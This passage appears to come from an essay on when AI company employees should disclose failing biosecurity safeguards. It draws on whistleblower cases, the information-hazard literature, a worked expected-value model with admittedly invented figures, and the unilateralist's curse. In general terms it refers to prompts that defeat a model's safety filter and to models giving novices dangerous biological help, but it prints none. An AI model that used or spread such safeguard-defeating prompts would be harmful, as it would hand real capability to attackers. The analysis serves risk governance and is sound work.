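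Becky McClain's case is the closest to an ordinary workplace dispute. She was a molecular biologist at Pfizer's laboratory in Connecticut from 1996 to 2005. She complained about safety problems, including desks next to biological experiments, and believed that a colleague's genetically engineered virus had caused her intermittent paralysis. Pollack and Wilson (2010) report that she had trouble learning the virus's genetic content because it was a trade secret. A jury awarded her $1.37 million for retaliation. Pfizer said it had fired her because she had not returned to work for 11 months, and that investigations by the company and the federal workplace safety regulator had found her workplace safe.

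McClain won without proving that the virus had made her ill, a claim the judge had dismissed before the trial, partly for lack of evidence. The verdict is therefore evidence that Pfizer retaliated against her, but not that its laboratory was dangerous. Pfizer appealed, and the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the judgment in *McClain v. Pfizer Inc* (2012), about seven years after she left the company. The judgment had by then grown to $2.3 million, according to The Day's *Appeals court backs scientist in Pfizer retaliation case*.

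Staff at AI companies should be careful about relying on this result. McClain sued under a Connecticut law that protects private employees' free speech, and Pfizer argued too late that she had not been speaking as a citizen. A company would certainly make that argument against a biosecurity researcher, whose job is to speak about risk.

Trade secrecy also creates a different problem at an AI company. McClain lacked the information she needed, while the researcher already has it and has to persuade someone else to look at it. Monforton (2010) suggested giving biotechnology workers a right to know what they were working with, so that employers could not withhold that information by calling it proprietary. An AI company could give a more sympathetic reason for withholding information, which is that it is hazardous. Sometimes that would be true, but an official should not simply take the company's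 word for it.

In another case, an insider spoke publicly. Followers of the guru Rajneesh contaminated food in Oregon with salmonella in 1984. *Bioinfohazards*, a LessWrong post by Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, recounts that the source came to light only when a leader of the group publicly voiced concern about a member and asked for an investigation of the group's laboratory. Investigators needed to know where to look, and the leader told them without disclosing a recipe, but only after people had fallen ill.

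These cases can't show how often insider reports succeed, because historians and journalists remember the dramatic ones. A report may leave no public trace if an official ignored it or if it led a company to fix a problem quietly.

### How a report could add to the danger

Each new reader of a report can copy, forward or lose it. Even a report without hazardous biological detail can, if leaked, show an attacker which model is worth trying.

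Warnings have led people to pursue biological weapons before. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) says that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own biological programme. Japan began developing biological weapons after other countries publicly renounced them, because it concluded that Western powers thought they were useful. In both cases, the information that mattered was that somebody serious considered the weapons worth worrying about.

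How much a leak matters depends on who the attackers are. Lewis and colleagues argue that if there are only a few, and they are sophisticated, it may be safe to share facts that are easy to discover, because those attackers probably know them already. If there are many unsophisticated attackers, not knowing even an easy fact can stop most of them. A model that gives novices expert-level help is dangerous mainly because it helps this second group, so the fact that a competent person could have worked something out is a poor reason for including it in a report.

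News coverage can make a technical document more dangerous by explaining its implications. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, gives the example of researchers who assembled horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA and published their methods. Journalists then explained the implications to a much wider audience. If a whistleblower's report leaked, a reporter could similarly explain to the public why an obscure test result was alarming.

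### What silence leaves in place

A confidential report, however, usually has few readers. Perhaps a dozen people at the Attorney General's office and one or two other agencies might read the researcher's letter, while the model could have millions of users. If its safeguards are failing, any of those users might get dangerous help by accident, and some may be looking for it. Keeping quiet avoids the small risk that the letter leaks, but it doesn't stop the larger number of people who can already use the model from getting that help.

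The case for insider disclosure is weaker when only the company's staff can use the model. The danger is then mostly in the future, and an attacker could first learn what the model can do from a leak. But a report before release also comes when the problem is easiest to fix and the company can still keep the model from outsiders.

Dangers do not always become visible on their own. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* describes how the United States realised in 2015 that it had been sending out live anthrax instead of inactivated anthrax for a decade, in 575 shipments to eight countries. If a laboratory system can miss that for ten years, an AI developer can plausibly miss a gap in a filter for a few months. Crawford and colleagues conclude that a world without whistleblowers is likely to be more dangerous, because regulators and ethics boards can't act on problems they never hear about.

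### An illustrative calculation

A simple formula helps to weigh these arguments. Let *q* be the chance that a report leads to a fix, and *B* the harm the fix would avert. Let *l* be the chance that the report's contents reach a capable attacker, and *H* the harm this would add. The report's net value is then *qB* − *lH*. Staying silent has a value of zero, because *B* already measures the harm that silence would allow.

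The figures in the table are invented. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI companies, and there are too few historical cases to estimate them.

| Option | *q* | *l* | *H* | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed report to an official | 0.20 | 0.01 | 10*B* | 0.10*B* |
| Summary to an official | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.5*B* | 0.145*B* |
| Summary published while the safeguard is still failing | 0.30 | 1 | 0.5*B* | −0.20*B* |

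On these numbers, both confidential reports are better than silence, and the summary is better than the detailed report even though it is less likely to bring a fix. The employee should prefer the detailed report only if the summary's *q* falls below 0.105, which means that leaving out the detail would have to reduce the original chance of a fix by almost half.

The result is sensitive to the chance of a leak, *l*. If *l* were below about 0.5% for both confidential reports, the detailed one would be better. Above 2%, the detailed report would be worse than saying nothing, while the summary would still be worth sending until *l* reached 30%. An employee rarely knows whether a government office's chance of leaking a document is 0.3% or 3%, which is a good reason to choose the summary, since sending it is better than saying nothing in either case.

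*H* could be ten times *B* because a leaked answer works without the model and stays dangerous after the company repairs the safeguard. A leak adds less harm if anyone can already get the same answer from the model. With the other figures unchanged, the detailed report becomes the better choice once *H* falls below 5.5*B*. The case for leaving out detail is therefore strongest when the model is unreleased or the flaw is hard to find, and weakest when the public can already get the same help easily.

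Even then, sharing the model's answers has to make a fix more likely. The probability of a fix, *q*, may be the same with or without the answers if the recipient is an official with no training in virology, but it might be much higher with them if the recipient is a qualified biologist. This difference is the argument for staged disclosure.

Publication is hard to justify because it makes the information certain to reach attackers. Publicity might double the chance of a fix, but with *H* at 0.5*B* it would have to raise that chance above 50% to do more good than harm. This value of *H* assumes that the published summary reveals an unrepaired flaw. If the company has already fixed the flaw, or the statement only repeats an ability the developer has announced, *H* could be close to zero and publication could easily be worthwhile. SB 53 does not explicitly protect an employee who publishes,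 but legal protection is a separate question from whether publication is worthwhile.

The formula leaves out false alarms. Suppose officials have a 5% chance of acting on a mistaken report, and the harm from wrongly delaying a useful model is a tenth of *B*. Subtracting the expected harm, 0.005*B*, would change nothing in the table. But the harm depends heavily on what the recipient is likely to do. Curveball's false alarm helped to justify a war. A state official who starts by requesting records can discover a mistake with little harm done.

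It is also easy to mistakenly credit a report with a fix that would have happened anyway. If the safety team is already repairing the filter and will finish on Friday, an outside report on Wednesday has a *q* close to zero, however serious the flaw.

### The unilateralist's curse

The calculation considers only one employee, but several people usually know about the same danger, and any of them can disclose it. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show why this makes harmful disclosures more likely even if everyone means well.

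In their model, each person's estimate of an action's value equals the true value plus a random error. If the action is harmful, most people will see that. But one person is enough to carry it out, so the decision rests with whoever has the most favourable estimate. If each of *N* people has a chance *p* of wrongly thinking the action worthwhile, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

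Suppose 20 people at an AI developer know the prompts that defeat a safeguard, and publishing the prompts would do more harm than good. If each person independently has a 5% chance of publishing them anyway, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

If each of them must first persuade an independent second reader, who makes the same mistake 5% of the time, the chance that both people in any one pair are wrong is 0.25%. The chance that at least one of the 20 goes public then falls to about 5%.

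Both results hold only if people make mistakes independently, and colleagues seldom do. The 20 people may have read the same flawed memo or learned biosecurity from the same manager. If they all made the same mistake, the chance of a wrongful disclosure would be 5% rather than 64%, even without a second reader. A second reader who shares the first person's assumptions is also less useful. If that reader accepts half of the first person's mistakes, the chance of a wrongful disclosure is about 40%.

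A good second reader has a different background from the whistleblower's. For most employees, the safest choice is an independent lawyer, perhaps one who has handled biosecurity cases, because talking to a colleague who has no authority over the problem may not count as a protected report. The lawyer can ask whether publishing the prompts is necessary without seeing them.

Bostrom and colleagues also suggest ways for people to correct for the unilateralist's curse without conferring. They can ask what they would believe if everyone else who knew the facts had decided against acting, since their own decision matters only in that case. In one version of the model, where the errors in people's estimates vary as much as the true values, each of four people should act only if they estimate the benefit to be at least one standard deviation above zero. People can also keep their own opinion but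 leave the decision to an existing institution or a majority vote. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they paused some genetic engineering research until a conference could agree on safety guidelines.

Reporting to the Attorney General also leaves the decision to an institution. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, offers a comparison with drug development. A researcher who finds a promising molecule with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later stages exist to catch the problems. A confidential report has later stages too, since officials can check it and decide to do nothing, but published prompts have none. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare catastrophes, weak regulation and new technologies, and names future AI as an example of all three.

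### When everyone stays silent

The opposite mistake is failing to report a real danger when disclosure would help. Bostrom and colleagues describe a reverse form of the unilateralist's curse, in which any one member of a group can block something useful. An internal process could easily create this problem. If a manager, a lawyer and a compliance officer must all approve an outside report, and each independently makes the mistake of refusing 20% of the time, a justified report would be blocked 49% of the time. SB 53 avoids this by letting a covered employee go straight to the authorities.

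Fear can have the same effect even if nobody blocks a report. If the danger is real and each of the same 20 people has only a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody does is 64%. If each must also win over a second reader who is just as reluctant, that chance drops to about 5%. The rule that prevented harmful disclosures would then also prevent nearly all useful ones.

The rule does much less harm if people are willing to report real dangers. If each insider has a 30% chance of reporting and each second reader has a 30% chance of agreeing, the chance that somebody reports is 85%. A second reader is therefore a good safeguard only at a company where staff feel able to speak. After OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in 2026, all their former colleagues had the same reason to stay quiet. When insiders share a fear like this, having more people who know about a danger may add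 little protection.

Bostrom and colleagues discuss a whistleblower's case as the main objection to their proposal. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. If he had followed the result of an imagined vote among those people, as they propose, he would have kept quiet. They reply that the vote could include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted the information. They also concede that unilateral action may have done more good than harm historically, though people may remember its successes better.

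*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on LessWrong, gives that concession more weight. It argues that loyalty, punishment and the habit of conforming already hold people back, so adding a principle of conformity would usually make things worse. One commenter adds that the model assumes everyone is acting for the common good, which was doubtful of the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret, since many had taken part in what the papers revealed. The same doubt applies to colleagues who approved an AI model's release or own shares whose value depends on it, so their silence is weak evidence that staying silent is right.

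The post is less convincing about dangerous technology. It says that the potential harms of sharing weapons technology are widely understood and that well-meaning people are at most a minor source of them. But staff at AI companies may not recognise hazardous biological detail. For example, a billing engineer could post a screenshot of a model's answer to show that a filter had failed, without realising that the answer was correct.

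The curse is therefore a strong argument against publishing prompts or a model's answers, because nobody can take them back, but a much weaker one against sharing a confidential summary. With a summary, the usual pressures to stay silent are probably the bigger problem.

### Restraint and openness among biosecurity authors

Biosecurity researchers have argued for years about how much to say publicly. Esvelt favours restraint and treats the horsepox work as an information hazard, whether or not its benefits justified the risks. *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* objects to the common defence that such experiments prove a danger is possible. By that reasoning, scientists could justify creating a new pandemic risk just to show that it exists.

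The objection also applies to whistleblowers. An employee who has seen a safeguard fail may be tempted to draw out increasingly harmful answers to strengthen the case. This creates new hazardous material when existing test records may already be enough to prove the point. *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* also asks for more transparency in how institutions review risky experiments, so limiting what is disclosed about methods is compatible with being open about who approved what. The researcher's letter to the Attorney General follows the same distinction.

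Crawford and colleagues argue for more openness. They complain that calling something an "info hazard" can end a discussion without anyone having to give reasons, even when the information is already public. Secrecy can also leave careful people ignorant of a danger, discourage newcomers from entering the field and prevent outsiders from stopping risky work. But they warn that poorly targeted whistleblowing can draw attention to the very information someone wanted to contain, and that a badly argued warning can make people dismiss a better one later. They also note that telling one key researcher can sometimes achieve almost all of the benefit with little of the risk.

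Lewis and colleagues describe a case in which secrecy backfired. In 2013 researchers reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence for safety, which also limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin worked. Withholding the sequence was understandable, but it left an alarming claim uncorrected for longer than necessary because few people could check it.

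When an AI company keeps a test result secret, the company could wrongly reassure itself or an employee could wrongly raise the alarm, and either mistake might last until someone independent looked at the evidence.

Lewis and colleagues recommend disclosing hazardous information in whatever way gives well-intentioned people the greatest advantage over attackers, rather than simply choosing between openness and secrecy. They also advise caution when a hazard is uncertain, because underestimating it usually does more harm than overestimating it. This supports leaving the prompts out of a first report even if they might turn out to be harmless.

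Advocates of openness and advocates of restraint disagree much less about a confidential summary than about publication. Both can accept a summary because it alerts somebody with power to the danger without revealing a method. Their disagreement becomes serious if the authorities do nothing. Advocates of openness might then say that the public needs to know which model is unsafe, while advocates of restraint would worry that attackers would learn it too. Whether to publish depends on whether users or other companies could do anything useful with the warning before the safeguard is repaired. The public can do little to protect itself. Public pressure could still force the company to act, but an attacker might exploit the weakness first.
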